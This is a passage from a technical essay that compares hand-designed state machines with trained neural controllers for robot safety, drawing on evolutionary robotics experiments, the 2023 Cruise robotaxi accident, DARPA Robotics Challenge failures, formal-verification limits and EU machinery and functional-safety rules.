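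The modules are another possible explanation. People who knew the e-puck wrote them, so Chocolate starts with working obstacle avoidance, while EvoStick has to evolve it. An experiment in *Automatic synthesis of controllers for real robots based on preprogrammed behaviors*, by Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen, helps to separate the two explanations because it used evolved recurrent networks throughout. A single e-puck had to remember two light flashes and make the corresponding turns in a maze. In one version, the network chose between three handwritten behaviours (follow the wall, turn left and turn right), and in the other it set the wheel speeds directly.

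The five best networks of each type had 16 trials each in a real maze. The networks that chose among handwritten behaviours solved 98 percent of runs in simulation and 95 percent in reality. Those that controlled the wheels directly solved 79 percent in simulation and 81 percent in reality, although one of the five did clearly worse in reality. So handwritten behaviours helped even when a network made the decisions. The results also show that evolved networks need not have a large reality gap, at least when a robot has no others to get stuck against. Some of the networks that controlled the wheels were faster than those using handwritten behaviours, because they could cut corners instead of turning on the spot.

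### Evolving the states as well

If the states themselves give a state machine its advantage, that advantage should remain when evolution also designs the behavior within each state. Den Toom (2019), at Delft University of Technology, tested this in simulation in *Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers*. Each state had its own small network connecting 24 sensor inputs to two motors, and evolution adjusted these networks together with the conditions for changing state. One task was to find a light and then get as far away from it as possible, and the other was to reach a light without hitting obstacles.

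The state machines scored about as well as ordinary evolved networks on both tasks, though neither kind of controller really solved the first one. Most of the machines spent nearly all their time in one state. On the first task, the share was 99.0 percent for the three-state controllers and 99.9 percent for the five-state controllers. When den Toom let the number of states evolve, it kept growing, but the robots still spent 99 percent of their time in one state.

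This fits the view that restricting a controller matters more than giving it states, since these machines had more freedom than a plain network but scored no better. The experiment used no real robots, so it couldn't show whether the machines would have lost less performance than the network outside the simulator.

Den Toom found weak evidence that using several states makes a controller more robust. For the obstacle task, only two of ten three-state controllers changed state during training, and den Toom compared them with the two best that didn't. With exact sensors, the pair that stayed in one state scored higher in five of six arenas. With noisy sensors, the pair that changed state scored higher in three of the six. In 200 runs with randomly placed obstacles, the pair that changed state reached the light 141 times and the other pair 121 times. With only two controllers on each side, the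 difference could easily come from the particular controllers rather than from the use of several states.

In another test, den Toom started the evolution with a working state machine designed by hand, with one state for driving to the light and two for avoiding obstacles. Within five generations, most of its descendants had lost the state changes, because they didn't raise the score. If a designer let an optimiser adjust the table of the robot that stops for people, the Stop state could disappear in the same way, since stopping takes time. The designer would have to keep that part of the table fixed and optimise only the rest.

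In a further version, a small network in each state chose the next state. These controllers used their states more and reached the light in 21.4 percent of runs with random obstacles, compared with 4.5 percent for the standard version. Den Toom acknowledges that this change makes the transitions harder to understand.

Readability was one of the reasons for the project, but den Toom argues for it without testing whether people understand the controllers. Each state has 24 inputs and two outputs, so it contains 48 weights and two constants. These 50 numbers are as many as EvoStick's entire network has, and a three-state machine has 150, plus the conditions for changing state. An inspector could see when such a robot changes state but would struggle to say what it does in each one. AutoMoDe's machines are much easier to read because their states have names that describe what the robot does,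 such as "stop".

### What trained controllers do now

The evolved networks in the swarm studies do not represent current training methods well. Researchers now train much more capable controllers, mostly for robots with legs or arms, and some of these transfer well from simulation to real robots.

*Hiking in the Wild* (2026) describes networks that learned to walk in simulation and then controlled a real humanoid without further training. The robot climbed stairs in ten of ten trials, went down them in ten of ten, and crossed a deep gap in eight of ten. It also ran at up to 2.5 metres per second. To change gaits, it stops, switches to a network for standing, and then switches to the network for the new gait. In effect, a small state machine controls which trained network runs.

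The same experiments show that the reality gap remains. A version trained without the method's treatment of terrain edges crossed the deep gap in 99.94 percent of simulated trials but only three of ten real ones. In simulation, the problem showed up in this version's score for landing area, which was 0.21 compared with 0.84 for the full version, but not in its success rate.

Other humanoids choose between skills without a separate mechanism. In *Terrain-Indexed Motion Priors and Geometric Support for Extreme Humanoid Parkour* (2026), a single network took a robot through four of five courses with mixed obstacles. The network used only the robot's own sensors to switch skills between obstacles, with no outside command. The 29-joint robot in *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026), which can climb high walls, adapted when the experimenters moved several obstacles by about half a metre during a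 run.

A state machine could choose between walking, climbing and jumping, but, as with the quadrotor, it would need another controller, in this case to coordinate the joints. Manipulation poses a similar problem, because an object such as a shirt can crumple in so many ways that it's hard to see which states and symbols the designer should list.

Trained robot arms now do such tasks with success rates that are useful, if far from what a safety function needs:

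| System | Task | Reported result on real robots |
|---|---|---|
| *CKT-WAM* (2026) | Sorting fruit, catching cubes, serving in an unstaffed shop, folding clothes | 83.3% on average, 45 trials per task |
| *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) | Packing boxes, making espresso, folding laundry | "Near-perfect" |
| *Learning to unfold cloth* (2026) | Unfolding garments in the air | 74% on average |

CKT-WAM's strongest competitor, another trained system, succeeded in 80.0 percent of trials. The difference is about six trials in 180 and could easily be chance. GigaBrain's improvement was larger, about 30 percentage points on box packing and espresso over a version trained with RECAP, the method that *π*0.6* (2025) had used for laundry, espresso and factory boxes a few months earlier.

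Some of the failures would also affect a state machine. When the arm that unfolds cloth came too close to the fabric, its depth camera gave incomplete or distorted images, unlike those in training, and the network did badly. A state machine with the same camera would get unreliable input symbols.

The published comparisons for CKT-WAM and GigaBrain are with other trained systems, and *Hiking in the Wild* compares its system with a weakened version of itself. These results show how well training works, but not that a state machine would fail. Developers presumably leave state machines out because they don't expect one to fold a shirt. They are probably right, but these comparisons don't test that judgement.

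The number of trials is also small. Even after ten successes in ten trials on the stairs, the true failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. The scores again measure whether the robot finishes its task. In *π0.7* (2026), a robot succeeds at driving through a self-closing door if it ends up inside with the door shut, so a run in which it bumped into someone on the way would still count as a success.

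### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares a hand-designed network with a trained one on the same robot and task. Duarte and colleagues compare two kinds of neural controller, but both were evolved. Someone may have published such a comparison elsewhere. Without one, the evidence about hand-designed networks has to come from ordinary state machines.

Chocolate's state machines have at most four states, so a designer could convert one into an exact threshold network by building the transitions from AND and OR units, supplying the random choices as an extra input, and leaving the six behaviours in code. The induction proof guarantees that this network makes the same decisions as the state machine. If it also runs fast enough for the robot's control cycle, its scores would differ from the state machine's only by chance, so comparing the two directly on an ordinary processor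 would teach us little.

The comparison would be more useful for networks whose behaviour can differ from the table, such as those on analogue chips. An experimenter could put one of Chocolate's state machines on such a chip as an attractor network, put an evolved network on an identical chip, and test both on the task with the forbidden areas. The experimenter should record every entry into a black area as well as the final coverage, since the existing score counts almost none of these entries.

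## Evidence from accidents and tests of what the proofs leave out

Recording every entry into a black area would show how often a swarm breaks the rule. A proof could show that the swarm never breaks it, but only if the robots' floor sensors can tell black from white. If a sensor reads black as white, a robot can drive into the area even though its state machine runs exactly as the proof describes. Every proof about a state machine depends on such assumptions, and investigations of accidents and competitions show how they fail.

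### What a proof about the table takes for granted

| Assumption | How it could fail on the three-state robot |
|---|---|
| The specification is right and complete | The table has no symbol for "the brakes are overheating" |
| The sensors produce the right symbols | The sensor misses someone in dark clothes |
| The surroundings behave as assumed | Nobody ever presses "reset" |
| Timing and arithmetic match the model | A control cycle takes half a second instead of a tenth |
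| The body can do what the controller commands | The wheels slide on a wet floor |

The assumption about sensors is easy to overlook because sensors don't appear in temporal-logic formulas. As Manganaris and colleagues explain, a labelling function assigns to each state the set of propositions that are true in it, and the formula refers only to these labels. The labelling function is correct by definition in a mathematical model, but on a robot a sensor and a program have to compute it.

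As an illustration, suppose that the three-state robot drives at 2 metres per second. The brakes act 0.1 seconds after the sensor detects a person, and they slow the robot by 2 metres per second squared. Before it stops, the robot travels

2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 1.2 metres.

If the sensor first detects someone 1 metre ahead, the robot hits them at about 0.9 metres per second, even though the machine enters Stop at once and every cell of the table is correct. Slowing to 1.8 metres per second would have prevented the collision, but the table doesn't include speed.

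The calculation also assumes that the person stands still. Someone who walks towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds the robot takes to stop, so the sensor would have to detect them from 2.85 metres away.

### A robotaxi that moved after it had stopped

In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise (2024) filed two reports on the accident with a California regulator, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with officials and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the reports' timelines and drew safety lessons from them.

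| Seconds before (−) or after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The taxi's software predicts paths for the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane that are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan, driven by a person, hits her at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The software sends the first braking command |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
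| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good |

Part of this resembles the stopping-distance illustration. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided hitting her if the software had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, when she had just landed 6.55 metres ahead. The software requested braking about half a second later than that, and the taxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

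Exponent also concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision. A computer should need less time than that to react, though a human driver would probably have needed all of it.

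The software didn't react to the Nissan because it compared each road user's predicted path only with the taxi's own, and didn't check whether two other road users might collide. The sensors had supplied the information, so the gap was in the designers' specification for the software.

The dragging had a different cause. Just before contact, the taxi's body blocked its laser sensors' view of all but the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it and classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the software would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but for a side impact it chose the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it pulled forward to find a place to stop.

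Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault had contributed. Koopman calls such problems functional insufficiencies, in which a system works as built but is inadequate for the situation. He also recommends assuming that both investigations present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain regulators' trust.

### How far the response was a fixed rule

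The accident looks like a case of a state machine receiving the wrong symbol and carrying out the correct transition for it, and the published evidence supports part of this reading. According to Exponent, the software assigned each collision a severity and a stopping manoeuvre based on several variables, including the type of object and the side of the impact. Cruise's filing for the recall that followed, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), also states that the response depended on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and the perceived severity.

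So the software sorted the collision into categories, which led to the manoeuvre. Neither document states that a state machine made the choice, or that anyone had proved anything about it. Cruise blacked out the tables in Exponent's description of the collision protocol, so outsiders can't tell whether the link from category to manoeuvre was a simple lookup or a more complicated calculation.

Even if the software had looked up its rules perfectly, it would have needed a better rule. The protocol treated every object other than a vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable road user, so the software did not have to recognise a pedestrian to detect a possible collision with one. A rule like "after contact with a vulnerable road user, stay still until a person releases the car" would have prevented the dragging whether the software classified the impact as frontal or lateral. This rule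 is equivalent to the three-state robot's Stop state, with a remote operator controlling "reset". A designer can make a controller safer by basing its most important transitions on the fewest and most reliable symbols.

Koopman recommends something similar. Remote staff had connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Waiting for them would have blocked a lane for longer, and he suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise's cars for obstructing traffic may have influenced the design. The designers had to weigh a safety property against a liveness property. A reader could have seen their choice in a state machine's table, but could not have judged from the table alone whether it was wise.

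Another explicit mechanism limited the harm. Cruise had defined five degraded states according to how much driving ability a car has left. The pedestrian's body resisted the taxi's movement and made one wheel turn differently from the others, which triggered one of these states and ended the manoeuvre. Without it, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The mechanism worked without a correct diagnosis because it relied on wheel speeds, which are easier to measure than the position of a person under a car.

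### Falls and errors at a robot competition

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response competition, offers a wider range of cases than a single accident, which can't show which assumptions fail most often. At the 2015 finals, robots had to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, use a drill and climb stairs while people supervised them remotely. For *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had gone wrong and compared their answers with videos. The control software they describe consists mostly of programmed plans and optimisation, not trained networks.

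Most of the assumptions failed for at least one team. One team's robot estimated the height of the ground with a 4-centimetre error and fell as it stepped off rough terrain. Another team had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Forearm motors on the Atlas, a humanoid that several teams used, overheated and shut down. Atkeson and colleagues' own Atlas rarely had both forearms working at once, so their plan to use both hands for the drill was a mistake.

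The robot CHIMP lost contact with its operators while driving and crashed the car, although the organisers had scheduled full communication for that part of the course. Atkeson and colleagues point out that the robot could easily have stopped by itself. The designer has to specify what happens when the signal disappears, as with the threshold network that receives no symbol.

People caused the most trouble. All of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. A comparable error with the three-state robot would be pressing "reset" and then "go" without looking up. The table allows that sequence, so no proof about the table can rule out the error.

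Three teams also had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, despite extensive testing in simulation and on replicas of the course. One of them, IHMC, had put particular effort into good software engineering. Atkeson and colleagues doubt that formal verification would have helped much, because the assumptions needed for a proof "typically do not fully address what can go wrong". They list sources of modelling error they had encountered, such as friction that changes with oil leaks and dust, variable communication delays, bending parts and ageing materials.

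Their experience deserves weight, but this is an untested judgement. Verification would not have stopped a motor from overheating or corrected a height estimate. It might have found some of the bugs, but Atkeson and colleagues don't describe them in enough detail to tell.

A simple runtime check did help Atkeson, Babu and colleagues. *No Falls, No Resets* describes their controller, which detects signs of a coming failure, stops what the robot is doing and lets the operator intervene. During a rehearsal, the padded cage around the robot's head caught on a door frame. The controller detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground instead of taking the next step. Like Cruise's degraded state, this check reacts to a physical quantity that reveals many kinds of trouble, so the designer doesn't have to list every cause beforehand.

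### When the surroundings break their side of the agreement

Designers who use reactive synthesis write their assumptions about the surroundings into the formula. Robot researchers often use GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic for which synthesis is relatively fast. A GR(1) specification has the form

assumptions → guarantees.

Once the surroundings violate an assumption, this formula is true whatever the robot does. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) points out that the controller may therefore behave arbitrarily. Suppose a delivery robot's specification assumes that nothing ever blocks the aisle. If someone leaves a pallet there, the robot can drive into it without violating its specification. The paper also warns that designers may choose assumptions mainly to make synthesis succeed, rather than because they are true.

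A controller can itself make an assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that do this. For example, suppose a robot must keep returning to a shelf, on the assumption that a cart in the aisle keeps moving out of the way. If the robot parks across the cart's only exit, the assumption fails, so the specification is satisfied even though the robot never reaches the shelf. The paper's remedy is to synthesise controllers that always leave the surroundings able to meet the assumptions.

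Because the assumptions are explicit, software can check them while the robot runs. *INPROVF* (2025) defines a violation as a combination of current inputs, current outputs and next inputs that breaks an assumption, and uses language models to help repair the controller. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) instead looks for a new skill that would make the task possible again. If an obstacle blocks the aisle, for example, the method might suggest a skill for going through a walkway. An earlier approach asked the user to add the assumption that the obstacle repeatedly leaves the aisle, which lets the tool synthesize a controller even though the obstacle may still be there.

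The three-state robot's safety property does not have this problem because it holds whatever anyone does, once the table covers every combination of inputs. Only the liveness property needs an assumption about the operator. A designer can find such dependencies by deleting each assumption in turn and rerunning the model checker.

Another option is to check a controller against many possible surroundings at once. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ain, Kole and colleagues, does this for a drone whose mission is a state machine with navigation states, a landing state and an emergency state. A solver searches, within stated bounds, for any arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits in which a flight violates the mission's requirements. If it finds none, the mission is safe in every such arrangement in the model, which no number of sampled simulations could establish. The result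 doesn't cover a site with more obstacles than the bounds allow.

### Proofs that fail when numbers are rounded

Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that even a tiny rounding error can invalidate a proof that treats speeds and distances as exact numbers. Their simplest example is a robot in a corridor, at distance *p* from a wall. Every *T* seconds it chooses a speed *v* towards the wall, and it can't reverse. The rule is

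*p* − *Tv* ≥ 0,

so the robot never covers more than the remaining distance before its next decision. With exact numbers, this rule is safe forever.

Now suppose that the actual speed can be up to δ higher than the chosen one. At the wall, the robot chooses a speed of 0 but may still move forward and hit it. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the same error can recur in every cycle. With an error of 1 centimetre per second, a robot that tries to stand still 1 metre from the wall could reach it in 100 seconds. The solution is to let the robot reverse and to require

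*p* − *T*(*v* + δ) ≥ 0.

At the wall, it can then choose a speed of −δ, which cancels the worst possible error. A mechanical brake that holds the robot still would also solve the problem, but the model would have to include the brake.

A more realistic case had the same weakness. VerSAILLE, the earlier method for proving that a trained network obeys a control envelope, used a cruise control envelope that allowed any acceleration within certain limits. Teuber and colleagues found that this envelope could not tolerate errors in the network's output. They changed it, proved the new version safe for errors up to a stated size, and generated code for a network whose rounding errors stay below that size. Their method treats bounded sensor and motor errors the same way.

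The threshold network hardly has this problem, because its weights can be off by nearly 25 percent. The network with smooth neurons has much less room for error. For *H* = 3.2, the induction requires a high output of at least 0.88, and the worst case gives about 0.886. If the hardware cuts off each output after eight binary places, the error is at most 0.004 and the proof still works. After seven places the error can be 0.008, which is too much. A slightly larger *H* would restore the margin, but a designer would only think to choose one if they knew about the rounding.

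### Whether an explicit specification makes faults easier to repair

Defenders of explicit specifications can accept all of this evidence and reply that faults are unavoidable, but engineers find and correct them sooner when they can read the specification. The cruise-control envelope supports this most clearly. Because the flaw was in a formula, researchers could find it by analysis before any collision and prove that the corrected formula works. The methods for repairing violated assumptions also require written assumptions.

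The Cruise accident only partly supports the reply. Investigators traced the second movement to two errors: the software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, and a map label was wrong. Cruise then updated one subsystem and reported that the taxi would have remained stationary with the update. If a single network had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, investigators would have had no "side impact" category to inspect.

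But nobody had found the fault beforehand by reading the protocol. Cruise also needed about three weeks of simulations and searches through driving data to establish when the problem could recur, because that depended on when the sensors would misjudge an impact, not on the rule. The recall filing doesn't specify what the update changed, so the update may have improved the rule, the classifier or both.

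The recall also concerned only the taxi's behaviour after a collision. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, was already looking into Cruise because of two reported crashes with pedestrians, and it had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Koopman notes that in the October accident the taxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane. A trained model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman objects that Californian law requires drivers to take due care and slow down, or otherwise protect the pedestrian. The taxi lacked an explicit rule for what to do about the prediction.

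Bugs reached the finals of the DARPA competition even though the programs were readable. Teams could explain many failures afterwards, which helps them improve the next version but does not protect a person standing next to the robot when it fails. The reply therefore works best when the fault is in the specification and someone analyses it before use. If the fault is in the sensors or the body, the specification at most helps an engineer rule out one possible cause.

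### Which gaps trained controllers share

Replacing the state machine with a trained network would not by itself have increased the drill bit's tolerance, cooled the Atlas's motors or let the taxi's sensors detect what was under its bumper. Sensor errors, delays, weak brakes and unreliable communications affect every controller. A proof that combines a trained network with a model of the robot's motion depends on the same measurements as the stopping-distance calculation. Training with varied friction, delays and objects can help a network cope with more of them, which makes failure less likely but does not set a limit on the risk.

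Some weaknesses are specific to controllers with explicit states. The machine can't respond to an event that has no symbol, so it continues as if nothing had happened. Memory can also prolong an error. A false "reset" moves the three-state robot out of Stop, and the robot won't return to Stop until the sensor reports the person again. A network without memory would recover as soon as its inputs were correct, but it also couldn't keep the robot stopped after someone had left.

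Switching can also cause physical problems. Atkeson and colleagues' controller changed to a different set of equations when a foot touched or left the ground, and the jumps in its commands could make the robot oscillate. They solved this by blending the old constraints into the new ones over a short period. A state machine that switches between movements needs similar transitions, which its table doesn't describe. Atkeson and colleagues also note that, in layered controllers generally, the upper layer can't plan around a problem in the lower layer that it has no way to represent. The crawling robot that went through the right states but barely moved had this problem.

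A trained network always outputs a command, even in a situation that nobody listed. The command may be sensible if the situation resembles the training data, but there is usually no way to know beforehand. The designer also can't fix a wrong command by correcting one cell of a table. Retraining may fix one failure and introduce another, so engineers have to repeat their tests or proofs for the whole network. For the three-state robot, a model checker can repeat the proof in a fraction of a second after a change to the table.

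### Extending proofs to sensors and physics

Some researchers are trying to replace assumptions about the physical robot with further proofs. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) presents a library for Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if a small core program can check every step. The library is meant for proofs that a physical system stays within bounds, such as those based on Lyapunov functions.

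*Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of proof to an estimator, designed by other researchers, that a humanoid uses for balance. It estimates the robot's tilt, which is the direction of gravity relative to its body. An accelerometer alone is not enough while the robot walks, because it measures the robot's own acceleration together with gravity. The estimator therefore also uses a gyroscope and a velocity sensor. It calculates an intermediate estimate of the vertical and uses it to correct a final estimate, which always has length 1.

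Let *z*₁ be the error of the intermediate estimate and *z*₂ the error of the final one. The intermediate error follows

d*z*₁/d*t* = −α*z*₁,

so it shrinks exponentially. For the final error, the proof uses the Lyapunov function

*V* = |*z*₁|²/(2α) + |*z*₂|²/(2γ),

where α and γ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. *V* never increases, and it can only stop falling when *z*₁ is zero and *z*₂ is vertical. Since the true and estimated directions both have length 1, a vertical error has either length 0, which means that the estimate is correct, or length 2, which means that it points in exactly the opposite direction. Affeldt and colleagues proved in Rocq, another proof assistant, that the estimate always converges to one of these two.

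The machine-checked theorem therefore still allows the estimate to converge to upside down when the robot is upright. The estimator's designers had argued on paper that this almost never happens, and that suitable values of α and γ make convergence as fast as needed in a limited region. Affeldt and colleagues have already proved that an estimate that starts close to the truth stays close, and they plan to formalise the designers' arguments later.

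They also separate the mathematics from sensor calibration and program correctness, which the proof does not cover. The equations assume exact measurements in continuous time. A constant accelerometer error would shift the estimated tilt, and the theorem does not bound this shift.

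## What safety standards and machinery law accept as evidence

Safety standards and machinery law require evidence about the whole chain from sensor to brakes. A manufacturer who wants to sell a robot must therefore cover sensor calibration and program correctness, which the proof about the tilt estimator leaves out.

### How an engineer assesses the Stop function

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on control equipment working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it. The standards bodies ISO and IEC build on its definitions in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

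Under these definitions, a safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. For the three-state robot, the event is a collision with someone in the aisle and the safe state is a standstill. The safety function includes everything needed to stop the robot: the person sensor, the Stop state and the brakes.

IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first among the ways to reduce a risk, followed by protective devices and then information for users. The Stop function is a protective device, so an assessor can ask whether a lighter or slower robot would have made that function less critical.

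The engineer then works out how reliable the function has to be. ISO 13849, a standard for machine control systems, bases this on how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they can get out of the way. A heavy robot in a busy aisle could seriously injure someone, and people are often near it. If they can usually step aside, the function needs performance level d on a scale from a to e; otherwise it needs level e. Level d requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average.

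Establishing this failure rate with 95 percent confidence just by running the robot would take about 3 million hours, or 340 years, even if it never failed. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and from the design, for example whether a second channel can stop the robot when the first one fails.

In the threshold network with Gaussian noise, some neuron misfired about once every twelve hours when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if only one misfire in a thousand were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 80 times the limit for level d. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.07 would cut misfires to about one in 7 million hours, but at 0.08 the rate would be one every 17,000 hours. A slightly warmer chip could therefore undo most of the improvement. The engineer would also have to show that the noise still follows the Gaussian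 curve seven standard deviations from its mean, which is hard to measure.

A chip breaking is a random failure. A systematic failure has a fixed cause in the design or manufacture, and engineers can remove it only by changing the design or the manufacturing process. If a cell in the state machine's table is wrong, the robot makes the same mistake every time the controller uses that cell. Running three copies of the network and taking a majority vote doesn't help, because all three produce the same wrong output. Reviews, tests and proofs are evidence against systematic failures. The induction proof for the threshold network is evidence of this kind, and it can't replace data on how often the chip breaks.

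### Neural networks in the functional-safety standards

The software part of IEC 61508 assumes that engineers write a specification, develop a program from it and check the program against it. ISO 13849 follows a similar sequence. TR 5469 points out that in machine learning, data usually determines the behaviour instead of a specification. It also states that mature functional-safety standards don't yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it. TR 5469 dates from 2024, so it doesn't show how the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, treats neural networks.

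TR 5469 proposes to classify AI by how a system uses it and by how well engineers can assess it. The usage levels run from A, where the AI is part of the safety-related system, to D, where it can't affect the safety function at all. There are three technology classes:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional-safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but additional methods can fill the gap.
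- **Class III:** no known methods are sufficient.

One way to apply this to the robot is as follows:

| Component | Usage level | Plausible class |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold network that decides when to stop | A | I |
| Trained camera network that produces "person" | A | II or III |
| Trained model that guides a synthesis tool | B, used only during development | II |
| Trained driving network behind the gate | C or D | II or III |

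The threshold network fits Class I because its specification exists before the network is built, and an engineer can check every combination of state and input. An attractor network on an analogue chip fits Class II better because its transitions succeed only with a certain probability.

The gate that blocks the driving network's commands outside Work could place that network at level D, where ordinary risk-reduction methods are enough whatever the AI's class. Nobody would then have to explain the network's weights to an assessor. But the network may belong at level C, which includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. If retraining makes the robot drive closer to people, the Stop function has to act more often and has more chances to fail.

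ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, in three parts. They registered Part 1, which contains requirements, as a new project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

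According to BSI, the series covers all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, and gives particular detail on machine learning. An assessor could therefore apply its requirements to a network whose weights were calculated, even where the committee was thinking of trained networks.

### From a legal requirement to a single weight

In the EU, a robot also has to satisfy machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Its third annex lists mandatory health and safety requirements, and some of them correspond closely to parts of the robot's network:

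| Requirement, in short | In the specification | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| A stopped machine restarts only after deliberate use of a control | "Go" in Stop leads to Stop | The three connections of AND unit 7 |
| Releasing an emergency stop permits a restart but doesn't cause one | "Reset" in Stop leads to Idle | AND unit 9 connects to Idle, not Work |
| The stop control has priority over start controls | "Person" overrides "go" | The weight of −1 from the raw "person" input to the "go" neuron |

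The last two rules concern controls that people operate, but the same logic suits a stop that a sensor triggers. The table is stricter than the law about restarting. The law allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without human intervention if this creates no hazard, whereas the three-state robot always waits for someone.

This correspondence is the main practical argument for calculating the weights. With cleaned-up inputs, the network has 45 connections and 19 thresholds, and an assessor can check which requirement each one serves. If a requirement changes, the designer can list the weights that have to change with it. A trained network may have just as few weights, but usually nobody can say what any single weight is for.

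Tracing a requirement is harder when states are spread over many neurons. An attractor network with 10,000 neurons has 100 million weights, and each can combine contributions from every state and transition. A requirement then corresponds to a term in the formula for the weights. The assessor would have to review the program that calculates the weights, then measure whether the chip holds those values.

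The regulation also allows authorities to request the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. For a calculated network, the manufacturer could probably answer most of their questions with the table and the formula. For a trained network, the training program and final weights would show how the manufacturer made it, but not why the robot stops for one person and not another.

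Other requirements lie partly outside the network. Once a machine has received a stop command, nothing may prevent it from stopping, so the command must not wait in a queue like the pick-and-place machine's. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned or, if there is an operational reason to keep the power on, monitor and maintain the standstill. Multiplying the driving network's commands by zero does neither, so the robot would need a relay that cuts the power or a separate check that the wheels aren't turning.

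### Does a fixed network have "self-evolving behaviour"?

The regulation has stricter assessment rules for products listed in Part A of its first annex. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...". A separate entry covers such systems when a manufacturer builds them into a machine instead of selling them separately.

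*Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law, confirms that the manufacturer can't assess these products alone. An independent notified body has to examine the design, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit.

The regulation defines neither "self-evolving" nor "machine learning", so "self-evolving" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it can change after the machine goes on sale. Parts of the text support this reading. Manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life cycle and prevent dangerous changes to its rules during a learning phase. The recitals that Parliament approved in April 2023, which appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), also describe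 machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous.

The testing company Intertek (2025) prefers a broad reading. It argues that a trained model is unpredictable and complex whether or not it continues to learn, and that its behaviour evolved during training. This makes sense as a safety argument, because freezing a network's weights doesn't make it easier to understand, but the broad reading fits the wording less well. Intertek also has a commercial interest in more products needing testing.

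A network with calculated, fixed weights falls outside the category on both readings, because nothing in it has learned and nothing changes in use. This is an interpretation of the wording, not an official ruling. It leads to these likely outcomes for the robot's stopping logic:

| Stopping logic | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Calculated network built into the robot | The manufacturer |
| Calculated network sold separately as a safety logic unit | The manufacturer if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement, otherwise a notified body |
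| Trained network with fixed weights | A notified body on Intertek's reading; on the narrow reading, as for a calculated network |
| Network that continues to learn in use | A notified body |

The second row differs because Part B of the annex lists logic units for safety functions, and manufacturers of Part B products can avoid a notified body only by following suitable standards. The robot as a whole may also need a notified body, for example because a trained model that detects people supplies the network with its symbols.

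The status of partly trained networks is less clear. The pick-and-place machine's designers chose its network's connections but trained their strengths. On the broad reading, a network made this way would count as self-evolving if it performed a safety function. So would a network whose weights were calculated and then fine-tuned. A learned model that only guides a synthesis tool isn't part of the finished controller, so it probably wouldn't make the controller count as self-evolving. A manufacturer who relies on the exemption should keep a record of how each weight was calculated.

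The classification could also change. The European Commission can add a category to Part A if the category poses a serious risk and meets one of several further conditions, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks. Analogue neuromorphic controllers could meet both conditions, even if their weights are calculated.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

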